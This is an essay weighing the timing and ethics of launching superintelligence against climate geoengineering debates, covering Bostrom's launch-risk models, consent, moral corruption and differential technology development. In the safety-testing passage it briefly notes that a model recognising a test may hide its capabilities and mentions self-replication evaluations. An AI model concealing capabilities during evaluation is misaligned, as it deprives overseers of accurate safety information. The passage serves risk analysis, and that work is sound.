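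Bostrom's result takes almost the same form. Ending ageing would remove about 2.4% of risk a year, and with s at 5% people would launch at about 33% under the formula above and 32% under his. Someone who would launch at 32% and someone who would hold out for 2% disagree mainly about whether the risk of waiting should include every individual death or only the end of humanity.

### Other models of timing

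The physicist Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs background risk against the transition risk of superintelligence. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. This is the formula above with f at 1 and r at zero, so Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all other dangers and add none. If the background risk never fades, extinction is certain in the long run without a launch, so launching eventually becomes right, however dangerous it remains.

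Binder's model also implies that different actors should choose different launch dates. If safety improves by 10% a year and humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, and cared only about that, would launch at about 9%. Making AI safer could backfire if it lowered the risk enough for such a government to launch, but not enough for the launch to be good for everyone.

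*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes instead that the danger comes from the state of technology at a given time. A society might be able to engineer dangerous viruses, for example, before it can detect and stop them. If it must pass through that period anyway, it does better to pass through quickly, because faster progress may raise the risk this year but shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does not make it more likely in the end.

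They illustrate this by imagining the world thrown back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the risk to fall eventually. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as wealth grows. In a simulation with a present risk of about 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

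That is a small gain from a very large acceleration, and it applies only when all the technologies that affect the risk advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Accelerating AI while safety research, law and biological defences keep their present pace looks more like that example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond well to danger, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

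The danger may instead come from introducing a technology, as it does in Binder's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of acceleration is then ambiguous. Introducing technologies faster doesn't change the total risk if each carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, but it raises the total if introducing several at once makes each more dangerous. Good policy can make acceleration safer even then, because some precautions protect against many dangers. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for instance, would help however many risky laboratories were operating.

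In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. As Bostrom summarises the paper, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If rich people gain little from becoming richer, they should stop early. Jones finds that society should accept a much larger total risk when AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives justify far more danger than greater wealth does, as in Bostrom's model.

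In Jones's model, the risk depends on how long society uses the AI, and waiting before starting does not reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the speed of development before the stopping point therefore does not affect the total risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include both growth from sources other than AI and safety progress from pausing or investing in research. These additions bring the model closer to the choice that AI developers face, because society gives up less by pausing if it can grow richer without AI, and gains more if it can use the pause to make AI safer.

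### Objections and replies

When Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, readers mostly objected to its assumptions about value. One commenter argued that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might make the world easier to understand, and he conceded that the wish for humanity to continue needed a separate analysis.

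That concession is a large one, because many people who exist now care what happens after they die. The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also doubts that it reflects what people want even for themselves. If someone asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000, he does not expect the answer to be 95%, 20% or even 1%. (He has a separate objection about consent, which does not depend on the numbers.)

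Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The arithmetic supports this worry, because if only living people counted, even a 3% chance that a treatment would give them 1,400 years of life would justify risking everyone's death.

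Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics. He wanted to find out what it implies because it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments usually base their decisions on an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. His critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

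The evidence about what people value is mixed. A third participant in the discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Birth rates are also falling, and countries keep burning cheap fossil fuels. This suggests that people care about the future less than they would if they took an impersonal view, but more than Bostrom's model allows for. It does not show that they are indifferent to extinction.

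In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the launch risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His model therefore treats a 30% chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that 30% of people die. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 30% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer that plan to the gamble, because it is sure to leave survivors. A defender can answer that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a risky technology to proceed. That may be right, but it is a moral claim that the calculation leaves out, and other such claims could count against the launch.

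Some critics were more worried about how people would use the paper. One commenter expected readers to remember the surgery metaphor and the slogan and forget the restrictions. Bostrom called this plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work. The paper states that the analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. Haggstrom regards such statements as a way for Bostrom to disown conclusions that his choice of topic encourages.

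### Counting future generations

Extinction is much worse on an impersonal view, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. If humanity could last a very long time, those future people could far outnumber the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely.

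The two views can lead to very different launch dates from the same facts. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. On Bostrom's person-affecting model, people should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. On the survival formula, with a removable extinction risk of 0.1% a year, they should wait about 65 years, until the risk is down to 2%. By then, at Bostrom's death rate, about four-fifths of the people alive at the start would have died. They would have given up their own chance of a cure to make later generations more likely to exist.

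*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the impersonal case for delay with rough estimates. It assumes that a superintelligence launched at the time of writing would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. A year's delay also exposes humanity to another year of risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, but the paper uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord to put the added existential risk at only about 0.003%. On these estimates, delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

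Other new technologies weaken that conclusion. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers that people might create add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might protect people from those dangers, whereas if it came last, they would have to survive all of them and then AI as well. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is still less than 0.1% a year, far below the one percentage point that a year of safety research is supposed to gain. But the risk might not be spread evenly. If a technology were about to give everyone the means of mass killing, having a safe superintelligence first could matter a great deal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that hurrying AI so that it arrives first could easily do more harm than good, because it would leave less time for safety research.

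Someone who gives some weight to both views can choose a wait between nine and 65 years. In the same example, waiting about 22 years instead of nine would reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by roughly a tenth on Bostrom's model, but it would also lower the chance of extinction at launch from 32% to about 16%.

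## Objections: the choice is not forced, and not for a few to make

The Arm the Future argument starts from only two options, catastrophe or aerosols, and Bostrom's calculation starts from only a choice of launch date. Critics object to limiting the options this way and to so few people making the decision for everyone else.

### Whether this is the emergency to plan for

A drastic measure can be the lesser evil in some imaginable situation without being worth preparing for. Gardiner asks how likely the situation is and whether a different emergency matters more. The nine-step argument includes only the premise that people *may* face the choice. That premise proves little without an estimate of the probability, because almost anything is the lesser evil in some possible future.

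The argument also treats the probability of a climate emergency as fixed. Gardiner points out that research could raise it, if governments cut emissions less because they expect aerosols to rescue them. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 10%, and having aerosols ready would halve the damage. Preparing then halves the expected damage if the chance stays at 10%, but does more harm than good if it pushes the chance above 20%. An advocate therefore has to believe that research will not double the chance of an emergency, which may well be true but is not one of the argument's nine steps.

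Hassabis can argue that his emergency has already begun, since people are dying of disease now. But the emergency that governments most need to prepare for might be losing control of AI rather than disease, and accelerating AI development brings that emergency closer.

### What else people could do

Gardiner argues that advocates of aerosol research reason as if an emergency were already here, though they themselves place it decades away. In his example, if a toddler is drowning in a pond within arm's reach, nobody should stop to discuss whose job it was to watch him, but if he might fall in next year, there is time to build a wall.

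He argued in 2010 that even if governments never regulate emissions properly, they could fund a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make clean energy very cheap by 2030. They could also store solar panels for rapid use in a crisis (a "Strategic Solar Panel Reserve") or set up an international programme to support climate refugees, and none of these options is an evil that needs to be excused.

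An advocate can answer that these measures serve different purposes. Britta Clark's *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* (2023) discusses David Keith's point that once emissions reach zero, temperatures stop rising but stay high. Aerosols could cool a planet that was already too hot, which solar panels could not do. The advocate can also reply that research has so far taken little money from anything else. By Clark's figures, funders worldwide spent just over $100 million on solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2021. This second reply weakens as the research grows, and Clark thinks that safe deployment within five to fifteen years would require vastly more of it.

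Another reply is that better options exist on paper, but no government will choose them. Gardiner doubts that anyone can hold this view consistently. He asks why a modest and responsible research programme would do any better if politics is so broken that emissions cuts, adaptation, clean energy and compensation are all hopeless.

Clark finds the same inconsistency on both sides of the debate. Supporters of aerosols often assume that governments will fail to cut emissions, but that the same governments will use aerosols responsibly. Opponents assume that governments could still manage an extremely fast and costly energy transition, yet would misuse aerosols if they had them.

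Clark's main example is an exchange about the world's poor. Joshua Horton and David Keith defended aerosol research partly because warming will hurt poor people most. Marion Hourdequin replied that if rich countries cared about the poor, they would already be cutting emissions and paying for adaptation, and that countries that do not care are unlikely to design a sunshade for the poor's benefit. Horton and Keith's answer was that countries acting purely for themselves might still help the poor as a by-product. Clark recommends that everyone in the debate assume, as that answer does, that powerful actors will keep pursuing what they see as their own interests.

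Her test is also awkward for both sides of the AI debate. Hassabis did not expect countries to act together on climate change in time, but he wanted them to agree on international standards for AI. The statistician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls for binding international agreements to restrain AI companies, so he needs to explain why governments that cannot agree on coal could agree on AI. Agreement on AI may be easier because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and Häggström doubts that China's leaders want to destroy the world any more than America's do. But if agreement is that much easier, countries could also agree to slow AI down.

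### What people owe for an emergency they caused

Gardiner observes that writers who say "we" may have to choose between catastrophe and aerosols conflate two groups. People alive now would cause the emergency, and people living in the second half of the century or later would have to face it. A landlord who knows the wiring is dangerous and installs a fire escape instead of calling an electrician has done something useful, but he has not done what he owes his tenants.

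Gardiner thinks that people who create such a danger must also help its victims find better alternatives, and compensate them if those are costly. The present generation might owe a very large fund, or a refugee programme amounting to a global safety net. It would owe even more if it neglected the danger partly because it knew later generations would have a way out.

This objection does not defeat the case for research, but it adds to its burdens. It can even support acting sooner. Gardiner suggests that if the threat is extreme, people alive now may have to try risky geoengineering on themselves to forestall it. *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (Preston 2011) replies to him with the related point that researchers who intend to use aerosols in their own lifetimes are not passing the problem on, because they are "arming the present". On this view, it would be more honourable to deploy early than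 to leave the job to our grandchildren, although scientists would then have less time to find out what the particles do.

With AI, it may be impossible to pay such a debt, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay or receive the compensation Freiman had in mind.

### Arguments that suit the people who make them

Gardiner uses "moral corruption" to mean bending moral argument to serve one's own ends. He thinks climate change makes this more likely for several reasons. Emissions harm people all over the world, so each country suffers only part of the harm from its own. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so much of the harm falls on people who cannot yet object. Philosophers have no settled account of what one generation owes another, which makes it hard to expose a weak argument for a convenient policy. A generation in this position will welcome arguments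 for carrying on as before, and will check them less carefully than it should.

Preston accepts that the danger is real but thinks people can reduce it. Corruption is worst when a generation pays for a little research and changes nothing else. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had recommended considering geoengineering only as part of a wider package of climate responses. The more seriously a government pursues the rest of the package, the less its research looks like an excuse. Freiman adds that people invested in any climate policy will naturally emphasize its benefits and downplay its drawbacks, so the problem is not unique to geoengineering.

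A suspicious motive does not make a premise false. Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, set out the factual and moral assumptions of the Arm the Future argument to separate the objections that undermine it from those that do not. The charge of moral corruption alone does not undermine the argument, because it gives people a reason to check the nine steps but does not show that any of them is wrong.

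A speaker who leads an AI company has interests worth checking. Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all have a professional stake in faster development, and Schmidt has a financial one. Häggström rejects the charitable explanation that such people do not understand the risk. Altman said in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the danger at 10 to 25%. They and Hassabis signed an open letter that year about the risk of extinction.

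He suggests that other beliefs and pressures influence company leaders. They may think that someone else will build the technology if they do not, or that humanity will be safer if their own company builds it first. They may be overconfident about solving the safety problem in time, and they face commercial pressure.

The belief that the right company must come first has repeatedly led people to start new AI companies. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI from distrust of OpenAI. Each new group of founders could sincerely say that the danger came from somebody else's company, but by adding another competitor to the race, they helped create the emergency they cite as a reason to hurry.

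None of this refutes Hassabis's claim that AI could help to make clean energy cheap. An oil executive who called wind power unreliable would have a motive too, but engineers would still have to measure how often the wind blew to find out whether he was right. A conflict of interest does justify asking for evidence from people without a stake, and asking the speaker what would change his mind. Schmidt, who said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, could say how much progress on emissions would persuade him to accept limits on data centres.

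Moral corruption may be a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument than for the arguments of people who run AI companies, even though he does not run one. Gardiner worries less about money than about a generation that counts its own interests and leaves out people who cannot object. The person-affecting view is designed to count interests this way. Everyone now alive has a stake in the conclusion that saving them from ageing is worth a gamble. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for postponing the impersonal analysis, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive first.

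### Options that nobody should entertain

Gardiner has broader doubts about lesser-evil arguments. Many are opaque because their advocates ask people to rank two bad options without saying what either would involve. "AI or climate change" is opaque in this way until someone specifies how capable the AI is, who controls it, and how hot the planet gets. Bostrom's formulas are much less opaque than Hassabis's talk of cavalry, because a reader who disagrees can point to the number that seems wrong.

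Some people also refuse to do evil whatever the alternative. Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Most people think he was wrong about that, but many would refuse to kill their innocent grandmother in cold blood to prevent some great evil, and they are not obviously mistaken. Bernard Williams, whose idea of agent-regret Svoboda used, described actions so bad that a decent person would not even consider them, because weighing them up as options would already be dishonourable.

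Gardiner suggests that planning for geoengineering may be unthinkable in this sense while people can still prevent the emergency. He illustrates this with what he calls the Survival Argument. If countries do not cut emissions soon, climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and a family may have to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Both are bad, but fighting is less bad, so the family should fight if it must choose. It cannot fight unless it prepares, so it should start serious preparations now, perhaps by taking the children out of school, training them in combat and building a fortified camp.

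The reasoning closely follows the Arm the Future argument, and few people would accept its conclusion. Gardiner considers it both a mistake and an evasion of responsibility, because the family would be arming itself for a disaster it ought to be helping to prevent.

How much this proves depends on what the family did wrong. One problem is that their preparations take over their lives. If they kept two weeks' food in the cellar and continued campaigning for lower emissions, they would not be evading anything. They are also preparing to save only themselves, possibly at their neighbours' expense, whereas anyone can use published research on aerosols.

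Crutzen's programme of modelling and small tests, alongside emissions cuts, looks more like the food in the cellar. The parallel still shows a gap in the nine steps. People might be right to choose something in an emergency but wrong to prepare for it now, because preparing could cost too much or displace something better. Schmidt's bet on AI, which accepted higher emissions for now, is closer to the fortified camp.

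Freiman finds the appeal to the unthinkable unpersuasive, because people need to know how risky it would be to do *without* geoengineering, and they can't know that if they refuse to think about using it. Preston also mentions the practical danger that a taboo in the countries most likely to do the research openly could leave it to countries that would do it in secret.

He also asks what environmentalists would say if the planet were warming just as fast from natural causes. He doubts they would stand by while drought, starvation and disease killed millions, and he thinks anyone who did would bear considerable blame. Nobody is at fault for the warming in this example, and much of the shame of cooling the planet disappears. This suggests that the shame comes from using aerosols when one could stop emitting, rather than from using them at all.

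### Choices that are right and still leave a stain

Gardiner thinks that if the emergency comes and aerosols are the lesser evil, the people who use them might be justified but still morally tainted. The mother in *Sophie's Choice* eventually kills herself, and on one reading she was right to see her life as ruined by a choice she could defend. Gardiner calls such a choice a "marring evil", meaning that it counts heavily against a person's life as a whole even though she was justified in making it.

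Spraying aerosols to cool the planet might morally taint those who do it, because it could harm people whom warming would have spared. If the spraying caused a drought, a farmer could lose his crop because of somebody's decision, even if that decision saved many more farmers elsewhere.

Svoboda thinks the right response is regret without guilt, and he contrasts two imaginary people. The Satisfied Geoengineer reasons that because aerosols were the best option, he has nothing to be troubled about. The Tentative Geoengineer can admit everything that troubles Gardiner and still know what to do. She says that everyone ought to have cut emissions and that spraying will hurt people, but that it should go ahead if nothing better is left.

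Svoboda also sees a problem with the claim that the people who caused an emergency cannot avoid doing wrong when they respond to it. A country that had ignored its duty to cut emissions might deploy aerosols together with a country that never had such a duty. The claim would then imply that the same deployment is both wrong and not wrong.

Preston thinks the moral stain is already there, because people failed to control their emissions while knowing the consequences, and that cooling the planet to protect human beings and other species might be an attempt to make amends. Freiman notes that the researchers may be blameless if they are campaigning for better policies and expect to lose.

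These replies help the people who have to make the choice much more than the people who forced it on them. Gardiner thinks it is a separate and serious wrong to put others in a position where they must do something they can hardly live with. He imagines a future generation facing such abrupt climate change that it has to burn large amounts of fossil fuel to prevent an immediate disaster, knowing that this will bring further catastrophes on the next generation. That generation's regret about burning the fuel would not excuse the people who put it in that position.

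### Blame for unintended harm

Someone would also have to answer for the harm that aerosols did by accident. It seems natural to blame a person who deliberately changes the climate more than the drivers and power companies that changed it without meaning to. Preston (2017), in *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, tests this intuition with the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that it is worse to cause harm intentionally than to cause the same harm as a side effect. On the version he uses, people bear less blame for a side effect, though not necessarily none, if four conditions hold:

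- Their final goal is good.
- The means they choose are morally acceptable.
- They foresee the harm but do not intend it.
- The good they aim at is important enough to justify the harm.

A poor country that burns coal to lift people out of poverty can plausibly meet all four conditions, but a rich person who burns fuel for luxuries will have trouble with the last. Preston then imagines a benevolent climate engineer who has overwhelming evidence that aerosols will do more good than harm. She intends to reduce the damage from warming, not to cause the droughts that may follow in some places. Unless there is something inherently wrong with managing the climate, her action is as defensible under the doctrine as the poor country's.

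She may deserve more protection. Nobody knows exactly whom the aerosols would hurt or how badly, whereas emissions are already doing visible harm. If other efforts had failed, she would also be acting under something like duress, which the law treats more leniently. Preston concludes that she might be less to blame for accidental harm than people who knowingly go on emitting. He thinks this strengthens the case for cutting emissions, because it draws attention to how much blame emitters already bear, and he does not offer it as a case for spraying.

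Some philosophers add a further condition, that no less harmful means would achieve the same goal. Anyone who thinks Gardiner's other options remain open will say the engineer fails this condition. Another objection comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that anything very close to what people are aiming at counts as part of their aim. In her example, cavers trapped by rising water blow up a companion who is stuck in the way out, and they can hardly claim they meant only to clear the passage.

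Similarly, a harmful change in the climate may be too close to a beneficial one to count as a side effect. This objection does not apply to emitters, because warming is nothing like the higher living standards they seek. But the comparison with the cavers is imperfect, because they cannot get out without removing their companion, whereas cooling would work just as well if no region dried out.

AI developers would find the test harder to pass than Preston's engineer does. They do not intend a catastrophe, and curing disease is a good goal. But Preston gave his engineer overwhelming evidence that the benefits would outweigh the harms, while Hassabis says that nobody can yet quantify the risk of losing control. Duress is also a poor excuse for people who would want to build the technology anyway.

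### Asking the people at risk

Someone who deserves little blame for a risk may still have needed permission to impose it. Häggström introduces this problem of consent with a story about a passenger riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

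Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody could calculate the odds of a disaster, billions of lives might be at risk instead of four, and he, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint. However, his example makes refusal easy because the passengers gain only five minutes. If one of them were having a heart attack, which is roughly how Bostrom sees humanity's position, she might want the driver to jump, but the driver would still have to ask the others.

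Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of causing a global disaster. He finds it hard to say how much risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he is wary of calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

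The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. This is a risk trade on far stricter terms than Bostrom's. Häggström puts the actual risk well into double digits. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

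He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, but he thinks their safety tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers everything a model might encounter in use. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run.

Häggström sees a precedent in the Trinity test. The physicists who studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI likewise judged in its GPT-4 report that the model probably could not replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but said that more research was needed, and both projects went ahead.

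Consent is hard to define for a decision that affects everybody. Häggström accepts that progress would stop if every person on Earth could veto new technology the way a patient can refuse an operation. But anything weaker leaves some people unable to opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that it should not be called informed consent. In 2025 Häggström therefore asked for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He thought people had a claim to this even if the technology turned out to be safe, because it would still transform their work and their societies.

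In *Full speed ahead!* he set a more definite standard, requiring at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thought suggested a "shockingly elitist mindset". If most people would refuse Bostrom's gamble, taking it for them because a calculation shows that they would benefit is an extreme form of paternalism. Bostrom could answer that he was asking only what would serve people's interests. A surgeon has to work out the odds before she can ask a patient to accept them, but she still needs the patient's consent before she operates.

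Häggström made a similar complaint about Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, he wrote, describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong, yet insists that pushing ahead is the only way to go. The essay ends with "We have no time to lose." Häggström thought this ending showed that Amodei saw himself as a kind of superhero and might launch superintelligence without asking anyone. This is speculation about character, and Häggström had called such speculation potentially uncharitable the year before. His point about consent does not depend on Amodei's character, because a modest executive who launched superintelligence without asking would impose the same risk.

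### Whether a majority could give permission

Waiting also imposes risks without consent. About 62 million people die each year, and those with fatal diseases never agreed to a delay. Suppose a "solid majority" means 60%, and 55% of the world wants superintelligence launched. The minority would block the launch, and some of the majority would die waiting.

One defence of the standard is that a sick person has no right to a cure that endangers bystanders. The passenger with the heart attack may not make the driver jump the bridge with strangers in the car. Societies let ambulances run red lights without asking every pedestrian, but public authorities make that rule, not the ambulance companies. Waiting also leaves the world able to vote again next year, which launching a fatal AI would not. This is a good reason to require more support for launching than for waiting, but it does not help the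 people who die during the wait.

Urgency can sometimes excuse acting without consent. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient because she cannot answer and cannot wait. But advocates of the Arm the Future argument expect their emergency to be decades away, which leaves plenty of time to ask for consent. Although AI could bring its benefits sooner, the people it would affect are able to answer.

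Future people cannot vote, and the living cannot consent for them. In one of Bostrom's examples, people alive today should launch at a 32% risk of extinction. If everyone understood his reasoning and voted for their own interests, the launch would easily pass Häggström's test. It would also be what Gardiner fears, a generation agreeing to gamble with everyone who might come after it. A majority vote could be necessary for launching, since it would protect the public from a few executives, but it would not be sufficient because later generations would still be unprotected.

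The standard also requires a decision that people can vote on, such as whether to start cooling the planet. But AI companies improve their products one release at a time, so a vote might come too early for anyone to know what they were approving, or too late to matter.

Polls give some idea of how a vote might go. Häggström wrote in 2025 that they suggested a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race towards superintelligence. He cited a 2023 news report that Americans did not want AI smarter than humans and a February 2025 report that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did. But people who want stricter rules may not want slower development, since they may want safer products just as soon. The United States and Britain together also have only about 5% of the world's population, and people in poorer countries, who might gain more from cheap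 medicine and energy, could answer differently.

A poll directly relevant to Bostrom's argument would ask people how large a chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life. It would also test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% chance.

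## The argument for hastening only the protective technologies

Some writers think governments and funders should speed up the technologies that protect people and hold back the ones that endanger them, an approach called differential technology development. This option is missing from both a vote on whether to build superintelligence and Bostrom's question of when to launch it, which treat technology as moving at a single speed. If the approach works, people may be able to fight climate change and disease without taking the risk of building superintelligence.

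### From Bostrom to d/acc

Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China may have been the first to try something like this approach. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom set out the modern version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up those that reduce threats from nature or from other technologies. He had conjectured that unless scientific progress stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could provide. If so, a ban only postpones a dangerous invention, but people can still influence which protections they have ready when it arrives. Sandberg imagines a history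 in which doctors invented vaccines before sailors began crossing oceans, which could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and philanthropists. Their model case was clean energy, which governments promoted to replace fossil fuels. They later described the approach as one consideration among several. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach.

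Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea among technologists with his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called his version "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the "d" stood variously for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. *Beyond Defensive Technology* observes that Buterin stressed speeding up defence more than slowing down offence, whereas Bostrom had stressed both.

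Buterin discussed restraint more in his second essay, which Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* dates to 5 January 2025. According to Coinlive, the essay proposed holding the users, deployers and developers of AI responsible for what it does, and creating a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware.

The idea has attracted some funding. Entrepreneur First, a British investor that helps people found companies, runs a programme for defensive technology named after Buterin's idea. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the dangers of AI. But much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its spending on protection depends on the success of a company that builds general AI.

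### How to sort technologies

Sandberg divides protective technologies by how they lower a risk. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology. A defensive technology leaves it unchanged but limits the harm, as seat belts do for cars. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger.

| | Fossil fuels | Modified viruses | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Carbon capture at power stations | Deliberate weak points in laboratory viruses | Methods for giving AI goals that are compatible with human welfare |
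| **Defensive** | Sea walls | Vaccines against whole families of viruses | Tools that detect AI-written scams |
| **Substitute** | Solar power | Vaccines that do not use a live virus for delivery | Specialised systems in place of general ones |

An official sorting proposals could start with three tests that Sandberg takes from earlier work on technological fixes. The technology should act directly on the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and it should improve on something that already exists. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA does well on all three. It can stop a dangerous order before it ships, testers can count the orders it misses, and companies already use it.

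Aerosol injection would count as a defensive technology because it limits warming without changing the power stations, but it does less well on the tests. It leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, and countries could argue for years about whether a drought was a side effect. Sandberg also requires that people be able to make the protective technology itself safe, which nobody has yet shown for aerosols.

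People have often misjudged whether a technology would be protective or dangerous. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, such as the enormous energy of nuclear reactions, or when the technology improves in small steps. He thinks it is hardest for general-purpose technologies, such as general AI, which have unpredictable effects and both good and bad uses.

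### Three ways to hold back aerosols

The first way is Cicerone's voluntary moratorium on testing and deployment. He hoped that unrestricted research would meanwhile "weed out bad proposals", and he wanted the public to join the discussion once scientists had good, concrete plans.

Gardiner asked why the rest of humanity should leave the planet's future to a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists, and why the public should have no say in the research's goals. He also pointed out that a rogue scientist or government could use whatever the others published. This last worry now looks weaker, because the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard study finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. Powerful states may be a greater concern, since Lazard finds that governments and companies increasingly pursue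 geoengineering for strategic advantage.

Later proposals gave governments a larger role. Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) suggested that governments agree on two widely separated thresholds of scale and risk, with a moratorium above the higher one. According to Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023), the Overshoot Commission, an international panel, called on governments to voluntarily adopt a moratorium on large-scale interventions and urge others to do the same.

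Even some people who think it is too early to deploy solar radiation management oppose a negotiated moratorium. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* argues that reckless governments would either refuse to sign a moratorium or ignore it, so it would mainly restrain careful ones. A moratorium could also be hard to lift. Countries agreed in 1982 to pause commercial whaling until scientists had assessed the stocks, and the pause has become a ban in practice. The article proposes instead that governments and researchers declare deployment premature, announce their experiments in advance and publish the results.

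Another problem with Cicerone's version is that it forbids tests. Reflective expects global tests to reduce uncertainty about the cooling effect far more than small experiments would. A government that kept to his moratorium could therefore learn a good deal from models but still lack the knowledge it would most want before deploying.

The second way is to stop developing the technology. More than 60 scientists and governance scholars launched the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in January 2022, and more than 640 scholars now support it. Governments that joined would agree not to fund development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or support it in international institutions. They could still fund ordinary climate science.

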